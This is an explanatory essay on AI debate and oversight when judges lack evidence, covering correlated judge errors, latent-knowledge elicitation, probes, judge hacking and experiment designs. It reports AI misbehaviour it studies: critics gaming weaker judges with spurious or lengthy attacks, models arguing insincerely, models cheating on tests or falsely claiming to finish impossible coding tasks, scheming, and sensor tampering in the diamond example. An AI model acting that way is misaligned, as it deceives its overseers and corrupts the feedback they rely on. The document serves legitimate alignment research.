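Honest sources can also agree on a falsehood. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges built from open-weight models, ρ was 0.21, so their votes were worth about 3.5 independent votes. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five.

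Stronger models did worse by this measure. Three frontier models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already reported that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, but in Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different companies shared their errors about as much as three models from Google did.

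Whether polling models helps depends on the question. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy in areas where answers are hard to verify, even with 25 times the compute of asking once. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a gain on reasoning problems. When DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the candidate solutions, selecting among them by agreement between different models was more accurate than taking DeepSeek's own most frequent answer, by 20 percentage points on a mathematics competition and 3.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

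The answer format may explain part of the difference. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely give the same wrong answer, whereas on a question like "heads or tails?" any two wrong answers are the same.

### Making one model's answers fit together

A single model's answers can also serve as a check on one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which labels a set of statements true or false without any human labels. It looks for the labels with the highest value of

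α Σ log P(label | statement, all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

The first part of the score is a sum that is large when the model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets its weight. The second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem correct. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it can recover from a bad start.

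The model then trains on its own labels. On a test of common misconceptions, this gave 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% from training on the correct labels. In another test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. People could not have taught the model this skill with their own labels, and few could have followed an argument for a particular answer.

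Wen and colleagues also built a task that the method could not solve, in which a poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance because nothing in its concept of a good poem pointed to the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this limit theoretically, proving that such methods succeed when the model's initial predictions closely match the process that produced the data.

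Coherence may also lead to the wrong concept, because labeling statements by "what most people would believe" can be as coherent as labeling them by whether they are true. The two sets of labels differ only on statements that most people are wrong about, and trainers have no correct labels for those statements.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about how to get a model to report what it knows when its trainers can't check the report. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. After some of these series, the diamond is gone but a tampered camera still shows it. To forecast that picture, the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering.

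The trainers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple scenes in which people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- **The direct translator** finds the predictor's own estimate of where the diamond is and puts it into words.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

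On a tampered scene, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there. As with the honest and instrumental policies, training on the simple scenes favours neither, unless people mislabel some of those scenes, in which case it favours the human simulator.

Like the instrumental policy, the human simulator may be simpler to learn, because it doesn't have to translate the model's knowledge into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The direct translator would then have to search all the points for the diamond and match its position to one of these descriptions.

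Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe one plausible system in which it would fail. Most later experiments test whether a method works on particular models, which is an easier question.

### What probes find

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, with weights chosen to separate true statements from false ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a test of one on a small model that had to say whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, though only half the conclusions followed. But given a random valid conclusion and a random invalid one, the probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time.

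Most of this hidden knowledge was already visible in the model's output scores, which it gives to every possible next word before answering. The gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the valid conclusion higher 89% of the time, but "yes" always scored higher than "no". Adjusting the gap by one fixed amount raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%. In a model 13 times as large, the probe ranked conclusions less than one percentage point better than the output scores did.

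The same experimenters asked the model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. When the path was too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps, the model did not work out the answer. The probe therefore ranked answers correctly only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from chance.

Probes can sometimes find an answer that a model was trained not to give. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Mallen and colleagues, who trained models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes on the middle layers often still found the correct answer.

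Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that their developers had trained to censor certain political topics. The models often made false statements about these topics but occasionally answered correctly, so they evidently had the knowledge. Asking a model whether its own reply was true detected false replies almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well with less compute. Several methods made the models more truthful, but none eliminated the false replies.

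In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answers and could tell whether the method had worked. When trainers take a probe that learned from statements they can check and use it on statements they can't, it has the same problem as the reporter, because it may have learned to track what people would believe rather than what is true.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that learn from easy questions or from no labels at all, and found none of them reliable. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a mathematics problem said that a character agreed with one of two solutions. When the task was to sort political statements into true and false, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

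Another of their tests mixed solutions to mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would give confident answers on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the values, but all the methods gave about equally confident answers on both. A trainer who used one of them to ask about the Roman coin might therefore get a confident "heads" from a model that had no information about it. Canavan and colleagues warn that trainers may not notice such failures, because they have no correct answer to check against.

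### Getting new evidence

Track records, imitative generalisation, peer prediction and elicitation can recover information a model already has. They cannot recover a lost fact, because nobody knows it. No way of questioning or inspecting a model can reveal more about such a fact than the surviving traces allow. A new observation can help if a trace survives that nobody has examined or understood, as with the pigment in fossil feathers.

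A new observation is often the simplest remedy for hidden facts and tacit knowledge. The judge can watch the recording of the coin, or a doctor can take a biopsy. Even if the result is inconclusive, the debaters can argue about it and the judge can check it.

Debaters can also help the judge choose what to observe. Suppose one debater says a patient has a tumour and predicts a 90% chance that a biopsy will find abnormal cells, while its opponent denies the tumour and predicts 30%. If the biopsy finds them, the odds of a tumour triple. If both debaters had predicted the same chance, the result could not have helped the judge decide between them, and the judge could have saved the expense of the biopsy.

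Trainers need not observe everything. Suppose a successful lie earns a debater 1 point, a lie that somebody exposes costs L points, and the trainers choose a share q of cases to check at random after the debaters have answered. Lying loses points on average if

L > (1 − q)/q.

If the trainers can afford 50 biopsies for 10,000 scans, q is 0.5% and the penalty must exceed 199 points. If they can afford 1,000, a penalty of just over 9 points is enough. Random checks also make the track record fair, because the checked scans are a random sample and the debaters can't tell in advance which scans will be checked. But if nobody could ever check the answer to a question, q is zero and no penalty works.

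The debaters must also be unable to fake the observation. Suppose the camera in the vault shows the diamond 99% of the time when it is there and 1% of the time when someone has stolen it. If the chance of theft was 50% beforehand, then given a picture of the diamond, the chance that it is safe is 99%. Now suppose that half of all thefts include tampering that always produces a perfect false picture. The camera then shows the diamond after about 50.5% of thefts, and the chance that the diamond is safe given the same picture falls to about 66%.

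A second camera helps little unless a thief has to tamper with it separately. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. They would rather have the predictor report the tampering.

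## What debate experiments show when the judge lacks the evidence

Most debate experiments give the debaters evidence that the judge lacks and let them reveal parts of it, so they test how well debate gets evidence to a judge. In the cases of the Roman coin and the coin on camera, however, neither debater has anything to reveal. Only a few experiments have come close to that situation.

### Evidence that the debaters could reveal

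In the game with handwritten digits, lying was much harder when the dishonest program had to name its digit at the start. The lies that still worked mostly involved 8s and 9s, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest this happened because the programs could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest program could not disprove an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. Even this simple game, then, probably contained some true answers whose best argument the honest program could not use, and the dishonest program won more often on those.

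*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results of the experiment Bowman described, in which people debated questions about a story the judge had not read. Nineteen people took part, and the science fiction stories averaged about 28,000 characters. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%, so judges could rarely guess the answer without help.

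In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge could be sure they were real. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which they talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies.

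Michael and colleagues examined why judges made mistakes. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found something similar when language models debated texts hidden from the judge. Most of the judges' mistakes in debate happened because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, choosing weak quotations or repeating old ones. In consultancy, by far the most common problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

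More skilful debaters could avoid many of these mistakes, but only because the text contained something better to quote. If a fact is lost, no better quotation exists, and if it is hidden, the debater cannot show the quotation to the judge.

Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Under this rule, if no argument can contain information about the answer, the judge should stop at once and report 50%. That scores −1, and each further round would only lower the score. Nobody asked these judges such a question, so we don't know whether they would have done this.

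### Judges who can see the question but not the answer

If debate helps only by supplying quotations, it should help less when the judge can already see everything. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

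In three of the tasks, only the debaters could see an article containing the answer. All but the weakest judge were more accurate with a debate than when they answered with no help. But every judge was most accurate when given the article, which supports the view that the simplest remedy for a hidden fact is to show it to the judge.

In five others, which covered subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. Debate helped much less in these. It made GPT-3.5 more accurate than it was when answering alone, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate. The strongest judge was as capable as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

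Stronger models have since produced better results on such tasks. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a second agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics and reported gains in five of eight pairings. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's accuracy by about 11 percentage points in both logic pairings and by 7.6 points in the strongest programming pairing.

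Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges in the unsuccessful pairings tended to summarise the critic's argument rather than check it, and when they did check it, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes.

Even the more successful judges depended heavily on the critic. In one of the stronger pairings, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong about hard problems, so part of this drop would have happened anyway. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it much of the time, even though it had instructions to verify the solution itself.

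If a judge often accepts a critic's word when it could check a program or a calculation, there is little reason to expect more caution about hidden facts, which it cannot check. The critic in these experiments was also free to agree with the solver and had no reason to mislead anyone. A debater in training may have a reason to mislead the judge, because its reward depends on the verdict.

### Judge hacking

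Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's mistakes rather than by having the better answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses an example from Wells and colleagues, who trained models to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions in front of a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make spurious criticisms. It emphatically condemned sound solutions, and sometimes it agreed with the solver at first, then attacked the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

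*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper published in August 2026, reports a more encouraging result. The experimenters trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before.

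| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because trainers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. They need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

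The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic's replies grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake. The DeepMind team thinks debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless trainers restrict the players.

These experimenters could recognise judge hacking because they could compare the verdicts with the correct answers. They also chose a subject in which sound criticism has an advantage, because the judge can sometimes follow it and see that it is right. A debate about a lost fact has neither safeguard. If the judge slightly prefers longer speeches or a more emphatic tone, training will reward debaters for catering to that preference, and no evidence will counteract it.

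### Judges who already have a view

Two studies recorded what the judges believed before the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. Debate moved these judges towards the facts more effectively than consultancy, though the effect depended on their prior beliefs and how strongly they held them.

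In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported an experiment with 507 people and ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no hidden text to quote, so the judges had to rely more on what the debaters told them than in the story experiments.

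The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while under consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate evidently corrected more judges than it misled. But the judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92 judges, and 92 judges guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

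The experimenters also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the rise was not statistically significant. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote produced a larger rise, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Discussion among judges was less reliable. On panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct minority had been more confident. On diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

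Evidence exists somewhere that settles each of these statements, so a judge who changed sides could be changing to the right one. With the Roman coin, a judge who starts at 50% already knows as much as anyone can. Any movement away from 50% is a mistake, even if the judge happens to pick the side the coin landed on.

### Questions that nobody can yet answer

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing test of whether judges stay at 50%, in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They collected questions that people disagree on or that nobody has settled, from moral dilemmas to matters of taste. The most relevant are 84 unsolved yes-or-no questions, such as "Are there parallel universes?"

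Five models each did three tasks. They answered questions with yes, no or debatable. They judged pairs of short answers, one for each side, and could declare a tie. In the debates, two copies of a model argued over three rounds, and a third picked a winner or declared a tie. The table gives the share of neutral responses to the unsolved questions.

| Model | Answering alone | Comparing two short answers | Judging a debate |
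|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91.7% | 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 1.6% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2% | 0% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 10.7% | 42.3% |

A model that called nearly all the questions debatable when answering alone usually named a winner once it had arguments to compare. Only the smaller Llama model declared a tie in most debates.

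Debate did less badly than comparing two short answers. Every model declared more ties after a debate, perhaps because the rebuttals exposed weaknesses on both sides. But the two roles used different instructions, which may explain the extra ties instead.

Radharapu and colleagues also tried replacing each short answer with a single word, such as "yes" or "no", and GPT-4o became extremely neutral. When each answer could run to 100 words, it nearly always chose a side. The longer answers could not have solved an unsolved problem, but they gave the judge something to prefer. Similarly, a judge who hears only "heads" and "tails" might see that it has no basis for a verdict, but lose sight of this when each debater adds a paragraph.

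The choice of debaters made little difference to how often a judge stayed neutral. On the unsolved questions, GPT-4o as the judge declared ties in 24% to 30% of debates, whichever of the five models was debating. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 6% to 11% and the smaller Llama model in 67% to 80%. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that a judge's stance is probably built into the model. The figures show this for how readily a judge takes sides, but a steady rate of ties doesn't prove that it favoured the same side each time.

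The experimenters also had to tell GPT-4o that it could stay neutral. When they asked for its answer without mentioning this option, it often chose a side. Something similar happens on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

There are two reasons not to read these results as a direct test of lost facts. First, an unsolved question may still have more evidence on one side, so a judge who leans that way is not necessarily wrong. Second, the judges may have been choosing the better argument without believing its conclusion. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges paid much attention to reasoning and presentation, and often declared a tie when both sides had argued well. This second possibility would still be a problem for training, however, because the winning debater gets the reward whether or not the judge believed it.

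Speaking order may help decide such debates. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models argued about 145 subjective questions on which each had shown a consistent view, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged them. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

Speaking order seems to matter less when there is an answer to find. With no evidence to decide the question, even a small advantage from speaking last could decide every debate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates where the models spoke in turn and those where they spoke simultaneously. In the digit game, with six pixels and a named lie, the honest program won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. These experiments used very different judges and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

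Carro and colleagues also told the models that the judge held opposing views, then let them choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side over the one they believed in. Sincere arguments were more persuasive in the debates, but another model rated the insincere ones higher in direct comparisons, especially for clarity and relevance. A trainer who rewarded the argument that looked best would therefore have tended to reward the insincere ones.

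### What moves people when they cannot check

Research on persuasion suggests what human judges might respond to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds about British policy in short text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

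The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

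People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot.

These people heard only one side, whereas a debater has an opponent who can object to false claims. That helps if the objection leads to something the judge can check. With the coin on camera, both debaters can describe the rest of the recording equally well. If they have equal space, length alone should favour neither. But training will reward whichever debater learns to fit in more specific detail, even though none of that detail helps the judge work out how the coin landed.

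The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. This fading doesn't help in debate training, where the judge gives a verdict immediately and the debaters learn from it.

### An experiment that would test lost facts

None of these experiments tests debate on a lost fact, and no other published experiment appears to, though the necessary parts exist in separate papers. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes matched pairs of language puzzles, one solvable and the other unanswerable because the experimenters deleted a single example. It does not use debate, but its survey of earlier tests finds that models often answer confidently without enough evidence. *Tool-MAD* (2026) uses debate to check facts, and its judge can reply that there is not enough information.

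A test of lost facts could combine the two ideas:

1. The experimenters write 800 short case files about a missing letter that one of two clerks has taken. They write each file before deciding which clerk it was.
2. They toss a coin for each file to choose the clerk, and seal the result.
3. They prepare three versions of each file. In the open version, a witness names the clerk and the debaters can quote the witness with a guarantee that the quotation is genuine. In the hidden version, the debaters read the witness's statement, but the judge has no way to check anything they report about it. In the lost version, there is no witness.
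4. Two debaters argue before a judge who has not read the file. Each may name a clerk or say that nobody can tell, and different judges hear the different versions.
5. The judge gives a probability for each clerk, and the experimenters then open the sealed results.

The sealed result still records the fact, so only the debaters and the judge lack it. Because the coin toss comes after the writing, nothing else in the file can favour one clerk. So in the lost version, judges will be right about half the time, however well anyone argues. If they do much better, information has leaked and the experimenters have to find out how.

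In the lost version, the judge's confidence is the interesting thing to measure. With the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used, and no penalty for extra rounds, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. A judge whom the debaters persuade, without evidence, to give 80% to one clerk will be right half the time and score −1.32 on average.

The open version guards against the opposite failure, in which a debater always says that nobody can tell. That debater would do well on the lost files but should lose on the open ones, where its opponent can quote the witness. Good debate training would make debaters say this more often in the lost version and rarely in the open one.

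In the hidden version, judges might at first do better than chance, because models may be less convincing when they lie. With 800 files, the experimenters would have about an 80% chance of detecting that judges beat chance if their true accuracy were 55%. They could then train the debaters to win and repeat the test. If the result of the proof based on Kovařík and Carey's model also holds in this experiment, the judges' accuracy should fall to chance once the debaters learn to lie as convincingly as they tell the truth.

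After training, repeating the version in which the judge lacks the evidence would show whether the debaters had also become better at making the judge confident without good reason. In that version, the experimenters could vary the word limit and the speaking order to measure how much each affects the judge's decision.

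## Does debate need to answer these questions?

If debate cannot support certain true answers, that matters for safety only if people need those answers. The case against relying on debate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Debate rewards a system only for what persuades the judge.
2. For some true answers, no debater can persuade the judge.
3. People need some of those answers to use powerful AI safely.
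4. So debate alone is not enough.

Christiano, one of the three inventors of debate, accepts the conclusion for roughly these reasons. When he introduced the idea of inaccessible information, he wrote that debate was unlikely to be a complete solution as AI became more capable, because AI systems would eventually know things that no debate would reveal. He added that he knew of no other approach that did better on this problem.

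The first premise follows almost directly from the rules, but it concerns only what training rewards. A system that learned to be honest on questions where lying loses the debate might stay honest on questions where lying would win. But the reward doesn't make it do so, and trainers who can't check the answer won't find out whether it has.

### Could a person from 1800 judge a claim about a video game?

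In 2022, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Rohin Shah discussed how much a judge has to understand. Hobbhahn imagined a time traveller who tells somebody in 1800, "Today I played Fortnite", while an equally knowledgeable opponent denies it. Fortnite is an online video game, so the traveller would apparently have to explain electricity, computers and the internet.

Shah replied that the judge doesn't need the whole explanation. The full explanation might be a tree of 2<sup>1000</sup> claims, but a debate follows only one path through it. If each claim splits into two, that path has about 1,000 steps. A debate about whether electricity exists might end with the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair push each other away slightly, which a person in 1800 could test.

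Hobbhahn objected that the traveller has to defend several claims at once, such as that the game could exist and that the traveller played it, while the opponent needs to refute only one. Shah answered that the opponent gets only one attempt, so it will attack the weakest claim. If that claim holds, the judge has some reason to trust the others. Hobbhahn accepted this.

A judge can sometimes check reasoning about things they don't understand at all. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Suppose both debaters agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that the object is unique. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy and consider it an open question whether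 real people can judge such arguments well enough.

Hobbhahn also asked whether anyone could teach quantum physics to a dog. Shah thought it might be possible in a billion years, but agreed that debate with dogs as judges would fail because their present abilities are below some necessary threshold. Nobody has shown that people are above that threshold for everything an AI system might know.

Their last disagreement was about how much time a debate needs. If accepted physics were badly wrong and both debaters knew it, the dishonest one could argue from the accepted theory and sound far more plausible. Shah agreed that a short debate would then favor the dishonest debater. Hobbhahn came to think this was less of a danger than he had supposed, because the honest debater can start by showing where the accepted theory fails and then introduce the new one gradually. They finally agreed that everything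 depends on debate's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Shah's replies weaken the second premise for arguments that are merely long or unfamiliar, provided the honest debater can find the flaws in its opponent's case. They help less with the traveller's claim to have played the game that day. The balloons may help to show that such a game could exist, but nothing available in 1800 can show whether the traveller played it. If the opponent says, "The game exists, but you spent today reading", the judge is in the same position as with the coin on camera. The second premise therefore holds for hidden and lost facts, whether or not it holds for long arguments.

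### Whether people can do without the missing answers

Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. Christiano defends it with an argument about competition. He argues that a company that made every decision by running experiments on things it could easily measure would use up everything it couldn't. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would struggle to hire. It couldn't even fully measure its own money, because a bank statement shows the balance but not who really controls the account.

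Christiano expects people who can use only accessible information to lose out in the same way to AI systems that can also use inaccessible information. The danger is greatest if those systems have goals of their own that they can pursue by gaining influence. In his view, people need to know specifically which plans are good for them to steer towards a good future, whereas a dangerous system needs only some long-term goal that it can track. For example, the goal could be its total reward over the next 50 years, which it might learn to predict by extending what it knows about the next 50 minutes.

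Irving, Christiano and colleagues had already given two replies in 2018. One was that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." The other was that people may not want answers that nobody can explain. A system that gives such answers may be more capable but less trustworthy, and people could still get most of the benefits of AI by waiting for a system they can check, if the delay is acceptable.

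Whether it is acceptable to wait for a supporting argument before acting on an answer depends on whether competitors wait too. Suppose two firms start out equal. One acts only on answers that its AI can defend and grows by 5% a year, while the other also acts on unexplained answers and grows by 8%. The second firm is a third larger after ten years and four times as large after 50. If a law or an agreement stops both from using unexplained answers, neither gains this advantage. The 8% growth rate also depends on the unexplained answers usually being right, which the second firm has no good way of knowing in advance.

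Irving has since defended a version of honest ignorance by comparing it to Newtonian physics. Suppose people have a theory that works within limits, and AI systems have a better one that no judge can follow. The debaters may still be able to show that a question lies outside the range where anyone has tested the old theory. People then don't learn the answer, but they know not to rely on the old theory for it. Irving thinks people may be able to manage with this limit, unless they face rivals they could beat only by using the better theory. Wei Dai, who often writes about AI safety and philosophy, was less hopeful, pointing out that nobody can say exactly where existing philosophical theories hold and that an adversary could exploit the places where they don't.

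Trainers also have to teach models to admit when they don't know an answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites figures that two developers published for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of attempts.

### Which safety questions are out of reach

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine plans to have AI systems do the research that makes later systems safe. That research has to end in an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't safely release a model to see whether it causes a disaster. They have to combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and probes of the model's internal workings.

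Test results are hard to combine when the tests may share an assumption. Suppose ten tests each give a result three times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the tests are independent and the odds start even, the odds that the model is safe become 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten depend on the same assumption and would fail together, the odds may be no better than 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the model is scheming. A debate could confirm every test result, and the judge could still get the wrong overall odds. Bowkis and colleagues think existing debate protocols may fail because none has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

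Safety questions therefore fall into different classes:

| Question | What stands in debate's way |
|---|---|
| Does this program send data to an outside server? | Little, if the judge can check the disputed line of code |
| Did an earlier model alter records that nobody kept? | A lost fact, if no other trace survives |
| Is this model scheming? | Largely a hidden fact, if the model knows and leaves no clue |
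| Do these tests together show that the model is safe? | Tacit judgement about how far the tests share weaknesses, and perhaps a very long argument |
| Will this plan harm us in ten years? | A forecast that combines several of these difficulties |

The question about ten years differs from one about a lost fact because the evidence has yet to appear. People will eventually be able to observe the outcome, but too late to train the system that gave the advice. Part of the question may be easy, since a debater can point to any harmful step that is already visible in the plan.

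The rest is a forecast about events that involve chance, which plain debate handles badly. A dishonest debater could describe 120 months in which something goes slightly wrong every month. If each setback has a 10% chance, no single month looks suspicious, but a fair forecast would include setbacks in only about 12 months. The honest debater can count the setbacks and show that there are too many, but Irving and colleagues doubt that every misleading forecast contains a giveaway like this. The honest debater could instead describe an equally plausible future in which the plan works, which suggests that neither story settles the question. However, a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a fair forecast.

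Christiano does not know whether long-range forecasts are accessible, because a model that is accurate about tomorrow may not be accurate over ten years. People can sometimes avoid needing such a forecast by choosing a plan they can reverse, but not every plan is reversible.

### What open questions do to training

If trainers leave open questions in the training set and an even-handed judge has to name a winner, the verdicts on those questions are random. No way of arguing wins more often than any other, but the random verdicts add noise. Suppose that better use of evidence raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points on questions that evidence can settle, and that half of all questions are open. The overall advantage is then 5 points. The number of debates needed to detect an advantage grows with the inverse square of its size, so training needs about four times as many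 debates as it would without the open questions. A judge who can say 50–50 avoids the noise, because both debaters then get the same reward however they argue.

A biased judge does more damage. Suppose a debater gains 10 points on open questions by being emphatic but loses 2 points on the others, because emphasis takes up room needed for evidence. If the debater uses one style for everything, emphasis raises its average score whenever more than a sixth of the questions are open. A debater that can tell the two kinds apart will be emphatic only on the open ones, however few there are. Once both sides have learned to do this, neither gains from it and each goes back to winning half the time, so trainers who watch only the rewards won't notice a problem.

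Averaging several verdicts reduces noise but not bias. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge voted eight times on each answer and the debaters received the average as their reward. If the votes are independent, this cuts the variance of the reward to an eighth. But if the judge gives 60% of its votes to the longer speech, the average will still favour it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors.

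### Who would sort the questions?

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge confidently. Removing those questions from training would stop them from adding noise and teaching bias, but somebody has to decide which ones to remove.

The trainers could sort questions by subject, as Buhl and colleagues do when they limit their system to technical questions about AI research and exclude value judgements. But subject is only a rough guide. "Is the diamond in the vault?" is an ordinary question unless a thief has tampered with the camera, and the trainers may not know if one has. The judge could sort the questions instead, but would miss the ones they were confidently wrong about, which do the most harm.

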